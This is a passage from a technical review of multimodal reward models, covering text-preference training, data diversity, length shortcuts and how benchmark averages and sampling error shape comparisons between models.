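The text stage contributes the most, 7.1 points, but removing it also removes the 40,000 examples of written reasoning. The two parts of Stage 2 add 1.6 and 2.5 points, which are close to the sampling error on this test. The version without Stage 3 still scores 72.6%, but it learned from the labels on the captioned multimodal pairs and was trained on real images during distillation, so it isn't a text-only model.

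The stages ranked in the same order in the earlier RoVRM experiments. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions about images, the chosen answers scored 82.0 with all three stages, 78.0 without the caption stage and 71.3 without the text stage. After text training, 5,000 visual pairs worked about as well as 83,000 without it. Using no visual pairs gave worse results, especially when the reward model guided reinforcement learning.

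The two projects differ on how much text is useful. Wang, Gan and colleagues got better results from 20,000 text pairs than from 40,000, after selecting pairs whose effect on the model's weights resembled that of the later training data. The MSRL researchers used 400,000 and argue that more would help. This may be because a model that has to reason before reaching a verdict can learn more from additional text, but neither project tests this.

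All the MSRL ablations use VL-RewardBench, which contains only answers about images, so it is much less certain how much training on text helps in judging generated images and video. A later version of UnifiedReward, which writes out its reasoning and had no comparable text stage, scores slightly above MSRL on both GenAI-Bench video (82.3%) and VideoGen-RewardBench (80.5%). Its base model and training data differ from MSRL's, but it shows that a reward model can reach this level on video generation without reinforcement learning on text preferences.

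### Which judgments improve with text data

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, reversed the order of training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multimodal pairs first, then added text pairs in a second stage at a tenth of the learning rate. The final dataset had about 190,000 pairs, about 70% of which included images.

On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% on general questions and from 42.0% to 80.0% on hallucinations, but fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on reasoning. On the text-only RewardBench, reasoning accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.8%. The model therefore got better at judging written reasoning but not reasoning about images, even though its training data included tens of thousands of comparisons on illustrated mathematics and science problems. These scores reflect both training stages together, so they don't isolate the effect of the text pairs.

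The untrained model's 63.0% on reasoning is also a baseline for two other reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The version of UnifiedReward that scored 73.6% on reasoning seems to have gained about 10 points from training. Jin and colleagues' generative model, which scored 59.0%, may have lost 4 points, though that difference is within sampling error.

*BaseReward* separates the effects of text and multimodal data more clearly because it trains a reward model on each dataset alone. The table gives the range of scores for the models trained on four text datasets and for those trained on three multimodal ones. The last two rows are from VL-RewardBench, and the others are from Multimodal RewardBench. The untrained model, also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged the pairs from a prompt.

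| Category | Untrained | Trained on text | Trained on multimodal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 55.7 | 62.4–68.9 | 61.2–67.3 |
| General preference | 54.1 | 57.3–65.6 | 49.2–62.4 |
| Knowledge | 60.3 | 64.4–67.8 | 59.2–68.4 |
| Mathematics | 65.9 | 72.8–76.7 | 75.1–79.0 (two datasets) |
| Coding | 59.6 | 44.0–53.4 | 41.8–57.2 (two datasets) |
| Safety and bias | 77.6 | 60.2–94.7 | 38.2–97.7 |
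| Visual question answering | 77.7 | 83.0–85.8 | 79.5–84.1 |
| General questions | 44.2 | 56.9–75.5 | 71.7–80.0 |
| Hallucination | 58.3 | 57.6–62.6 | 78.4–95.5 |

Text data helps with correctness, knowledge, mathematics and even visual question answering, where it works about as well as multimodal data. The base model can already interpret most of the images in these questions, so it may mainly need training in using its existing knowledge to form a preference.

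Hallucination is the clear exception, with the best text-trained model scoring almost 16 points below the worst multimodal one. It's less certain whether text training helps a little here or not at all, because Wang, Wang and colleagues measured only 42.0% for the same untrained model. Different prompts could explain the difference.

Coding scores fall after training on either text or multimodal data. Safety scores vary so widely that the contents of a dataset seem to matter more than whether it includes images. The researchers credit text data with improving both mathematics and safety, but the two multimodal datasets do about as well or better on mathematics.

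The table probably makes both text and multimodal data look better than they usually are, since it covers only datasets the researchers kept for their final mixture. A reward model trained on SHP, a text dataset they rejected, scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench. Two of the multimodal datasets they tested also produced scores below 50%.

The table omits reasoning on VL-RewardBench because the published reasoning scores for the text-trained models appear to be wrong. Each one equals the average of the model's other two category scores. If the overall scores in the same paper are right, the true reasoning scores lie between about 41% and 60%, below the 63.0% that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured without training. Training on text preferences may therefore have made the model worse at judging visual reasoning, but the evidence is indirect.

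Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Adding multimodal pairs to the text data didn't improve BaseReward's judgment of text. The researchers recommend a separate reward model for text-only prompts.

### Better judgment of images or of wording

A higher score after text training could mean that the model checks images more carefully or that it has become better at recognising a good answer from its wording. The hallucination results in *BaseReward* favour the second explanation for models trained only on text.

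The evidence from MSRL is mixed. MSRL also tested caption-trained models on VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions in place of the images, and their accuracy was between 73.8% and 75.5%. The finished model scored 75.9% with the images. Descriptions written by a stronger model therefore seem to contain nearly everything needed for these judgments. This leaves little evidence of visual skill beyond what a good description provides, though it doesn't show that the model ignores images, because captions carry information from them.

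One of the published examples that the researchers present as a success also raises doubts. The model's caption describes a building as historic, but its reasoning then criticises an answer for treating the building as historic, on the grounds that the image doesn't support this.

RoVRM provides some evidence of better visual judgment. It uses AMBER, a test that counts both invented and real objects in image descriptions. When a reward model trained only on visual pairs picked the best of eight answers, 29.0% of its picks contained hallucinations, and the picks mentioned 50.8% of the objects they should have. When the model was also trained on text and captions, hallucinations fell to 23.9% and coverage rose to 53.2%. Since coverage rose, the model wasn't simply choosing answers that said less. The result isn't conclusive, because the model could still have learned which phrases tend to accompany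 invented objects.

It is unclear whether the text preferences caused the gains in generated images and video, where there are no written answers to compare.

Removing the image at test time shows whether a model uses it, but not what the model learned about images in training. *Same Reward, Different Skills* shows this with models that answer geometry questions. The researchers replaced every training image with a plain grey one, then tested the models on real images. The 3-billion-parameter model still gained about half as much as it did from training on real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly four fifths as much. Most of the smaller model's gain disappeared when the researchers removed the test images. A text-trained reward model could likewise need the image to score well without having become any better at interpreting images.

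A more informative test keeps both answers the same and changes the image so that the other answer becomes correct. A judge that relies only on wording will give the same verdict both times, so one will be wrong. For generated images, the test could keep both images and change the prompt so that the preference should reverse.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, used a similar method to test nine judges on written solutions to questions about images. They edited each image so that a false statement in the solution became true, then measured how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted how often it changed when they only re-encoded the image.

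A judge can use the image and still score low on this test, because it may miss the edit. The researchers therefore also checked, using unedited images, whether each judge preferred a correct solution to one with a false visual detail. If the false detail is as plausible as the true one from the text alone, a judge that ignores the image can't do better than 50%. On one set of 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision found the false detail every time but scored zero on the edited images.

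Running both tests on MSRL with and without its text stage would help answer this. If text training improved visual judgment, the full model should be better than the version without the text stage at finding false details and at changing its verdict when the image changes. If text training mostly improved the judgment of wording, the full model would keep its lead on VL-RewardBench but do little or no better on these tests.

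## The argument for more diverse training data

Adding text pairs is one way to vary what a reward model learns from. Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues go further and recommend training one reward model on many task types together. Neither paper sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A reward model judges reliably when the outputs resemble the comparisons it learned from.
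2. Existing preference datasets contain a narrow range of comparisons.
3. Adding a new task type widens that range more than adding the same number of pairs for an old one.
4. Training on several tasks together costs little accuracy on each of them.

If all four claims are true, a developer who can collect another 50,000 pairs should collect them for a task type missing from the data. The claim about new task types matters most, because without it the advice is only to collect more data. It is also the hardest to test, since adding a task type nearly always means adding new datasets and more pairs too.

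### Reliability near the training comparisons

The fall from 91.4% to 68.1% when Li, Wen and colleagues moved their reward models to other datasets supports this premise. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* adds a mathematical reason, at least for a linear scorer on a frozen model. The frozen model turns each answer into a vector h, and the score is w·h, where w is the set of weights that training adjusts. For each pair, let d be the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the best w satisfies

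D w = (β/λ) × average of [ sigmoid(−β w·d) × d ]

β is a scaling constant, λ is the strength of the penalty, and D is a matrix that weights the penalty in each direction. The sigmoid term is the probability the scorer assigns to the wrong order, so pairs that are harder for the scorer count for more.

If D treats all directions alike, w is a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs. Suppose the frozen model represents smoothness of motion as one direction, and no training pair differs along it. Then w has no component in that direction, so smoothness doesn't affect the score even though the frozen model can detect it. This result is idealised, because the optimiser the researchers used doesn't minimise exactly this objective, and a reward model that updates the whole network can change h as well as w.

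Resemblance to the training data isn't enough for a reward model to pick winners reliably. A linear scorer trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V picked the winner in only 55.1% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. Updating the whole model raised this to 63.7%. The premise therefore holds only when the model can learn the preference. It is also rather vague, because these papers mostly treat two pairs as similar if they come from the same dataset.

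### How narrow the existing data is

The two projects that recommend mixing tasks use much the same data. Wang and colleagues take all 10,000 of their video-generation pairs from VideoDPO, and Jin and colleagues take 10,000 of their 11,795 from it. For generated images, both projects use EvalMuse, Open-Image-Preferences and a version of the Human Preference Dataset. A flaw in VideoDPO would affect both reward models, so their agreement on video is weaker evidence than it looks.

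A large dataset can still be too narrow to train a reward model that generalises across task types. MMPR, the largest of the eleven datasets tested in *BaseReward*, has 2 million pairs. A reward model trained on it scored 95.5% on hallucination, but only 49.8% on general preference and 41.8% on coding.

Combining datasets within one task type doesn't solve the problem of poor generalisation across task types. R1-Reward's training set has about 200,000 pairs from several sources, including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. The model trained on it did better than the model trained on MMPR on general preference (62.4%) and coding (57.2%), but scored 38.2% on safety and bias, where the MMPR model scored 97.7%.

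The R1-Reward set offers only limited support for variety. The model trained on it averaged 74.0% on the multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for the model trained on MMPR, which has ten times as many pairs. But the lead comes from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a test from the same project as some of the R1-Reward training data. The MMPR model scored higher on the other two benchmarks.

### More pairs or more task types

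Li, Wen and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity by training on random samples of VLFeedback. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent and includes models trained on the other two datasets for comparison.

| Training data | Instructions | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, small sample | 3,000 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 67.3 |
| VLFeedback, larger sample | 5,000 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 68.3 |
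| VLFeedback, all | 79,000 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 16,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Using 26 times as many instructions raised average accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets from 78.8% to 79.3%, which is well within sampling error. Accuracy on RLHF-V stayed below 70%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A random sample of 3,000 instructions probably contains most of the kinds of comparison in VLFeedback, so the other 76,000 add little new.

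The comparison with the other datasets is less exact because the table lists the number of instructions, not pairs. VLFeedback has four answers per instruction, which can form up to six pairs, while POVID and RLHF-V have one pair per instruction. The small sample could therefore hold up to 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID but more than three times as many as RLHF-V. The advantage over POVID still holds, because the small sample leads by almost 20 points on the RLHF-V test with at most a similar number of pairs.

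This experiment supports only half of the premise. It shows that more of the same data can be nearly useless, but all three datasets contain text answers about images, so the experiment can't show that adding a new task type would have helped more.

Wang and colleagues come closer with their test of unbalanced mixtures, in which they varied the number of training examples for each task. The table also includes their single-task models, each trained on all the data for the task being tested, and the full UnifiedReward model.

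| Video-generation examples | Examples of each other task | Image understanding | Video understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task models | none | 47.4 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 69.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 58.1 | 73.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 60.2 | 74.3 | 64.9 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 61.5 | 75.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 61.1 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
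| 30,000 | 30,000 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| 66,600 | 50,000–68,700 | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 77.2 |

The smallest mixture has 40,000 examples across all tasks, while each single-task model is trained on 50,000 to 69,000 examples of its own task. The model trained on the mixture still comes within 2 points of the single-task models on video understanding and image generation, and beats them on the other two tests. On this evidence, adding 30,000 examples of other tasks helps roughly as much as adding 40,000 to 59,000 examples of the same task.

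That comparison is the best support for the premise in these papers, but it is rough, and Wang and colleagues didn't set out to make it. The lead of almost 11 points on image understanding comes from VL-RewardBench, whose filter makes gains hard to interpret. In video generation, 56,600 of the single-task model's 66,600 examples are individual scores, while the test uses comparisons, so the single-task model's advantage in useful data may be small. The video column may also be mislabelled, as it seems to be in their transfer matrix. If it comes from VideoGen-RewardBench, the single-task figure to compare is 62.4%, and the mixture's lead is larger.

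The same table shows that quantity also matters. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 examples of every task raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.8 points. The full mixture, which is about twice as large, added another 4.0 to 6.9 points without any new task type. The flat result on VLFeedback may therefore reflect that dataset more than a general rule.

### Pairs with a stated criterion

Training data can also vary in the reasons for preferring one output. Jin and colleagues took pairs of outputs from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a criterion that one output in each pair would satisfy. Three smaller models then checked the labels. A criterion can favour the output that most people would like less, so the reward model has to use the criterion to judge such a pair correctly.

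These pairs number about 69,000 and cover text, questions about images, and image generation. Training without them lowered the discriminative model's overall score from 65.36% to 58.67%, with ties included.

| Judged task | All data | Without stated criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | 75.30 | 54.92 | −20.38 |
| Image questions | 60.23 | 49.80 | −10.43 |
| Video questions | 68.85 | 64.79 | −4.06 |
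| Audio questions | 70.59 | 55.74 | −14.85 |
| Text-to-image | 58.35 | 59.14 | +0.79 |
| Text-to-video | 64.08 | 61.06 | −3.02 |
| Text-to-audio | 63.99 | 64.00 | +0.01 |
| Text-to-3D | 67.88 | 64.90 | −2.98 |
| Image editing | 58.95 | 53.71 | −5.24 |

Most of the loss in accuracy is in judging text. Accuracy on generated images didn't fall, although about 17,000 of the missing pairs were for that task. The result for audio questions is more encouraging, because neither model trained on any audio pairs. The model seems to have applied to audio what it learned about following criteria for other kinds of answer.

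The loss probably has more to do with the format of the missing pairs than with their number. The reduced data still has 50,000 text pairs, and it is hard to see why losing the other third would lower the score by 20 points. But every pair in the benchmark comes with a written criterion, and the missing pairs were the only training examples in that format. A model that has never been trained to use a criterion may ignore it. The experiment shows that training with criteria helps on a test with criteria, but not that varied criteria make a model better at judging ordinary pairs. A more informative experiment would replace the missing data with 69,000 ordinary pairs and test on a benchmark without written criteria.

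### What joint training costs

Wang and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy when the training mixture was unbalanced. With video generation fixed at 10,000 examples, tripling the other tasks' data cut its share of the mixture from 25% to 10% and its accuracy by 1.7 points. Doubling the video-generation data more than made up the loss. They conclude that larger tasks can overwhelm a small one during training, and they recommend balanced sampling.

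The mixture's lowest score matched that of the single-task model, which scored 69.4% with far more video-generation data. Imbalance seems to reduce the benefit of joint training without making it worse than single-task training. A developer with few video pairs could repeat them during training, though repetition added at most 1.6 points when Wang and colleagues tried it on single tasks.

Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that diversifying the training data does little harm to performance. Their full mixture never scored below the best narrower version by more than sampling error, whereas the version trained only on generated images and videos scored 23 points below the full mixture on text, with ties included. Of the four premises, this one has the most consistent support, at least for mixtures of up to four task types.

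### Shortcuts in mixed data

Li, Wen and colleagues argue that even large and varied datasets contain many shortcuts, including some that people can't see. But mixing two datasets helps when they have opposite shortcuts, as POVID and RLHF-V do on length. In an equal mixture, the preferred answer would be the longer one in about 50% of pairs, so length alone would reveal almost nothing about which answer was preferred. If a developer pooled the two training sets at their actual sizes, the figure would be about 40%, because POVID is three times as large, and favouring short answers would still improve a model's accuracy on the training pairs.

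A model can also keep both shortcuts if it can identify which dataset a pair came from. It could favour short answers for POVID-style questions and long answers for RLHF-V-style ones. New task types make this easier, since a request to compare two videos differs clearly from a question about a photograph. All of UnifiedReward's image-understanding examples come from LLaVA-Critic, and adding video data does not remove any shortcuts that dataset contains. Training on several datasets per task should therefore reduce shortcuts more than training on several tasks with one dataset each, though none of these experiments tests this directly.

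A preference for longer or shorter answers can appear even with data designed to avoid it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses altered captions as the losing answers, and two thirds of them are the same length as the originals. Yet on the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the scorer on a 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8%, while the one on an 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to length, because one scorer favoured shorter answers and the other favoured longer ones. A similar preference may explain part of the wide range of safety scores in *BaseReward*.

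### The choice of comparisons

Another objection is that the kind of comparison matters more than the number of tasks or sources. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares caption edits with RLAIF-V, whose pairs contain answers written and labelled by AI models. A typical edit changes one fact but keeps the author, style and length of the original caption, so the changed fact is nearly all that the scorer can learn from.

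They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 15,000 pairs of each kind. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Multimodal RewardBench column leaves out safety and visual question answering, and the last column leaves out test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | What training changed | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
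| Captions with one fact changed | linear scorer | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Captions altered in several ways | linear scorer | 58.4 | 67.9 | n/a |
| RLAIF-V | linear scorer | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | whole model | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

With the model frozen, training on one-fact edits beats training on RLAIF-V by 3.0 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 4.9 on VL-RewardBench. But the advantage disappears when the whole model is trained on RLAIF-V, which then does better on Multimodal RewardBench and about equally well on the pairs without overlap. The captions are also longer, so the scorer trained on them had more than twice as much training text. Each result comes from one run. The experiment doesn't compare a varied dataset with a narrow one, since both sets of pairs come from a single source.

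Comparing the two sets of caption edits is more relevant to variety. The broader set adds captions with shuffled sentences, captions with the end of another caption attached, and captions from a different image. Using the broader set raised accuracy by 1.0 point on one benchmark and lowered it by 3.0 points on the other. The researchers warn that this set also introduces differences in length, so the added variety may not have caused the loss.

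Training only with captions from other images was worse. The model reached 99% on pairs of this kind but did no better than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. A model can tell a caption about horses from one about a kitchen by checking which fits the image's topic, but both answers in a real preference pair usually fit it. Adding many such pairs would make a dataset nominally more diverse but teach the model almost nothing it needs to compare real answers.

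The overlap with RLAIF-V covers 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs the researchers used. On those pairs, models fully trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models that hadn't seen the data, but they had no lead on the remaining pairs. Jin and colleagues had earlier trained on RLAIF-V too, so their hallucination scores above 90% may be partly due to overlap between the training and test data.

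### Specialised reward models in practice

According to *BaseReward*, the vision-language model MiMo-VL uses one reward model for text-only questions and another for multimodal tasks, while GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses different reward strategies for different categories of data. These choices show that specialised reward systems can work, but not that one shared model would have done worse.

*BaseReward* offers some direct evidence for using a separate reward model for text. After training on the same text pairs, language models without vision judged text better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding a text-only reward model, Qwen3-8B, to an ensemble that averaged the scores of two vision-language reward models raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7% and left multimodal accuracy at 82.6%. The argument for a separate text model here depends on its base model being better at judging text,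 because mixed training data hadn't made the vision-language model worse at it. A separate text model is also easy to use, since software can choose the reward model by checking whether the prompt contains an image.

Wang and colleagues compared a specialist with a generalist more directly for generated images. They trained the image generator SDXL on preferences from UnifiedReward, and separately on preferences from a reward model trained only to assess image generation. The resulting images scored 68.28 on PickScore with UnifiedReward and 66.12 with the specialist, compared with 57.82 for the original SDXL, so the specialist produced about four fifths of UnifiedReward's gain. PickScore is itself a reward model, so these scores don't directly measure which images people prefer.

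A specialist reward model makes most sense for a task that has many preference pairs and its own strong base model. Video generation has neither in these projects, with about 10,000 pairs, mostly from one source, so training on data from other tasks looks most useful there.

### An experiment with the number of pairs fixed

Testing the argument properly would require changing the number of task types while keeping the number of distinct pairs the same. VideoDPO's size suggests a total of 10,000, because a model trained only on video generation couldn't easily get more. The training sets could look like this:

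| Training set | Task types | Datasets | Pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one dataset | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| One task, four datasets | 1 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Four tasks, one dataset each | 4 | 4 | 2,500 |
| Four tasks, four datasets each | 4 | 16 | 2,500 |

The crucial comparison is between training on one task from four datasets and training on four tasks from one dataset each. Both use 10,000 pairs and four datasets, so a difference between them is much easier to attribute to the tasks. The single-task runs should be repeated for each of the four tasks, in case one is unusually good training for the others. Every model should start from the same base, receive the same number of updates, and be trained several times with different random seeds. The main practical difficulty would be finding four independent datasets of generated video.

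The tests should use unfamiliar datasets for the four trained tasks, plus a few task types absent from all the training data, such as image editing. Each test would also need roughly 1,900 pairs to detect a 3-point difference between two models that are each right about 70% of the time, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to fail on the same pairs. The largest task in Jin and colleagues' benchmark has 529 pairs.

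If the argument for diversity is right, the four-task models will score clearly higher on task types absent from training and only a point or two lower on the trained ones, despite having a quarter as many pairs for each. If models trained on one task from four datasets do just as well on the absent types, the benefit comes from varied sources, and developers could get it without adding tasks.

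## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Most papers on multimodal reward models report one accuracy figure per benchmark for each model. The figure averages results over many kinds of pair, so large gains on some kinds can cancel out large losses on others. This happened when Jin and colleagues trained a reward model only on generated images and videos.

### The main benchmarks

Three of the four main benchmarks contain only text answers, nearly all of them about images. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs in the paper by Li, Wei and colleagues and 1,247 in the public version: 181 general questions, 749 about hallucination and 317 about reasoning. It is hard largely because it was filtered to keep pairs that small models got wrong. The Gemini models scored above 95% on random pairs with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% on the benchmark itself. Readers can learn little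 from an accuracy figure unless they know how the researchers chose the pairs.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a broader test, with 5,211 answer pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, a single model wrote both answers, so that style would reveal little about which was correct. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, and the researchers discarded about 40% of these pairs because the reasoning was flawed. The public version omits 500 pairs about hateful memes, leaving 4,711, so older scores need adjusting. GPT-4o's published 71.5% becomes 72.8% on the public pairs, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

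MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, which cover multiple-choice questions, long and short answers, safety and video.

Only the fourth benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), includes generated images. It provides 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three are generation tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, and interleaved generation, where the output mixes text and pictures, as in an illustrated story. The fourth is reasoning about images, where a solution may include sketches. For the three generation tasks, nine AI judges first compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then judged each remaining pair.

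The table gives the highest score on each benchmark in the 2026 papers by Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues and in *MSRL*.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 83.5 | Zhang and colleagues' final model |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | 80.5 | MSRL, 8 billion parameters |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 94.7 | a reward model trained on MM-RLHF |
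| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 76.3 | Gemini 3 Pro |

The model with the highest score in the table is a poor general judge. It was trained on data from the same project and scored close to chance on VL-RewardBench.

Even within one task type, a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.0% on GenAI-Bench images, but a Qwen2.5-based UnifiedReward scored 59.8% on text-to-image pairs in Hu and colleagues' test. They suggest that reward models trained on images from older generators do worse on images from newer ones. They also filtered out the easiest pairs, which probably explains some of the difference.

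### Same macro accuracy, opposite strengths

Benchmarks with several categories usually report one of two averages:

overall accuracy = correct verdicts in all categories / total number of pairs

macro accuracy = sum of the category accuracies / number of categories

Overall accuracy gives more weight to larger categories. Hallucination makes up 60% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, so Li, Wei and colleagues recommend macro accuracy, which gives every category the same weight.

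*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several reward models on this benchmark, including the paper's own, VL-MDR. The results for four of them show how much the choice of average matters.

| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.75 | 79.84 | 60.88 | 72.98 | 68.82 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.11 | 65.29 | 60.25 | 66.16 | 68.55 |
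| UnifiedReward-Think | 77.35 | 72.50 | 65.62 | 71.45 | 71.82 |
| VL-MDR | 71.27 | 75.17 | 69.09 | 73.06 | 71.84 |

Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward have almost the same macro accuracy, but Skywork-VL Reward's overall accuracy is 6.8 points higher. The percentages imply that it judges 109 more hallucination pairs and 2 more reasoning pairs correctly, but 26 fewer general pairs, for a net lead of 85 pairs. In the macro average, one general pair counts about as much as four hallucination pairs, so the 26 general pairs almost offset the 109 hallucination pairs.

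A developer cannot tell from either average which of the two models to use. For a chatbot that mostly describes photographs, Skywork-VL Reward looks better, because it catches many more invented details. IXC-2.5-Reward leads by 14 points on open-ended requests.

VL-MDR has the highest overall and macro accuracy, but a different model comes close on each. Skywork-VL Reward gets only one fewer pair right overall, though its macro accuracy is 3 points lower. UnifiedReward-Think is 0.02 points behind on macro accuracy and 1.6 points behind overall.

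The choice of average can also affect conclusions about training methods. For each question, VL-MDR picks three of 21 criteria, such as object counting or geometry, scores the answer on each, and combines the scores with weights that depend on the question. Chen and colleagues trained one version with preference labels for each criterion and one without them. The labels raised macro accuracy from 65.9% to 70.0%, about twice the gain in overall accuracy, which rose from 68.7% to 70.8%.

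### How large a difference has to be

If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the 95% margin of sampling error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, the margins are as follows.

| Test | Pairs | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | ±6.9 |
| General questions in VL-RewardBench | 181 | ±6.7 |
| One task in Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 1,000 | ±2.8 |
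| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | ±2.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | ±1.3 |

These margins apply to one model's score. The difference between two models' scores is less certain because both scores contain error. Zhang and colleagues report 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 82.2% for BaseReward, and call this the best performance so far. The lead is 1.3 points, or about 16 pairs, but the margin of error for the difference between two separate scores of this size is about 3 points, so the two models may well be equally good.

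When two models judge the same pairs, a fairer comparison uses only the pairs on which they disagree, because the others don't help show which model is better. If two similar models disagree on 100 of the 1,247 pairs, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 1.6 points. If they disagree on 400, it is about 3.1. This calculation requires each model's verdict on every pair, which benchmark papers don't usually publish, so *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* had to treat GPT-4o's scores as if they came from a separate sample. On that basis, its largest scorer's lead over GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench was so small that confirming it would take 13 times as many pairs.

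The 6.9-point margin of error for MM-RLHF-RewardBench is too narrow because many of its pairs share a prompt. Results in Chen and colleagues' comparison are consistent with 46 prompts, or between three and four pairs per prompt on average. A model that misunderstands a question may get every pair for that question wrong. If models always got all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, the test would amount to 46 independent observations, and the margin would be about 13 points. The true margin is between 7 and 13 points.

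Macro accuracy usually has a larger margin than overall accuracy, since it gives small categories more weight. For Skywork-VL Reward on VL-RewardBench, the margin is about 3.1 points on macro accuracy and 2.5 overall.

Differences in how researchers run a test can affect scores far more than sampling error. Reported scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs are 42.0%, 58.3% and, in Chen and colleagues' table, 21.8%. With 749 pairs, sampling error is under 4 points, too small to explain these gaps, so any claim about how much training improved this model depends on which score is used as the baseline.

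Published scores for the same trained model also vary. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), the paper that introduced IXC-2.5-Reward, gives the model's macro accuracy as 70.0% instead of 68.55%, which would put it ahead of Skywork-VL Reward. UnifiedReward's hallucination score is 78.4% in its developers' results and 58.6% in Chen and colleagues'. Both report a macro accuracy between 66% and 67%, because Chen and colleagues' higher score on general questions makes up for most of the difference. Someone comparing only the macro figures would miss the gap in hallucination scores, which may exist because the two groups tested different versions of the model.

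### The weakest category

Worst-category accuracy is a model's lowest score in any category. It shows whether a model with a good average still fails in one category. The table uses Chen and colleagues' results on Multimodal RewardBench, with mathematics and coding counted separately.

| Reward model | Overall | Weakest category | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-MDR | 69.0 | coding | 45.2 |
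| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.1 | knowledge | 54.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 66.7 | safety | 55.3 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.6 | coding | 50.5 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.7 | coding | 44.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 61.6 | coding | 44.7 |

The model with the best overall score reaches 78.2% on mathematics but is probably worse than guessing on code. A developer who used it to train a coding assistant could be rewarding the wrong programs.

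The result depends on how finely one divides the benchmark. If mathematics and coding count as one reasoning category, as in the benchmark's own list of six areas, VL-MDR scores about 61% on it, which hides the coding failure. If categories are very small, their scores are noisy, and the lowest of several may be low only by chance. The video category of MM-RLHF-RewardBench, for example, seems to have 25 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 4 percentage points.

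Accuracy within a single topic category can also hide a failure. Hu and colleagues looked at reasoning problems where one solution contained images and the other only text. GPT-5's accuracy on the whole reasoning task was 70.2%, but on these problems it agreed with the human label 88.2% of the time when the better solution contained images and only 38.9% of the time when the better one was text. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

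Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of text-to-image outputs with 79.7% accuracy when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one. The second figure is more relevant to someone using a reward model to train an image generator, since all the images being compared come from that generator.

### When a category measures length

A low category score can have a cause unrelated to the category's topic. The publicly available safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench are all about social bias. A typical question asks whether the person in a photo is rich or poor, and the right answer is that this is unclear. On these pairs, the scorers in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* got 99.8% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one, because they had opposite preferences about answer length.

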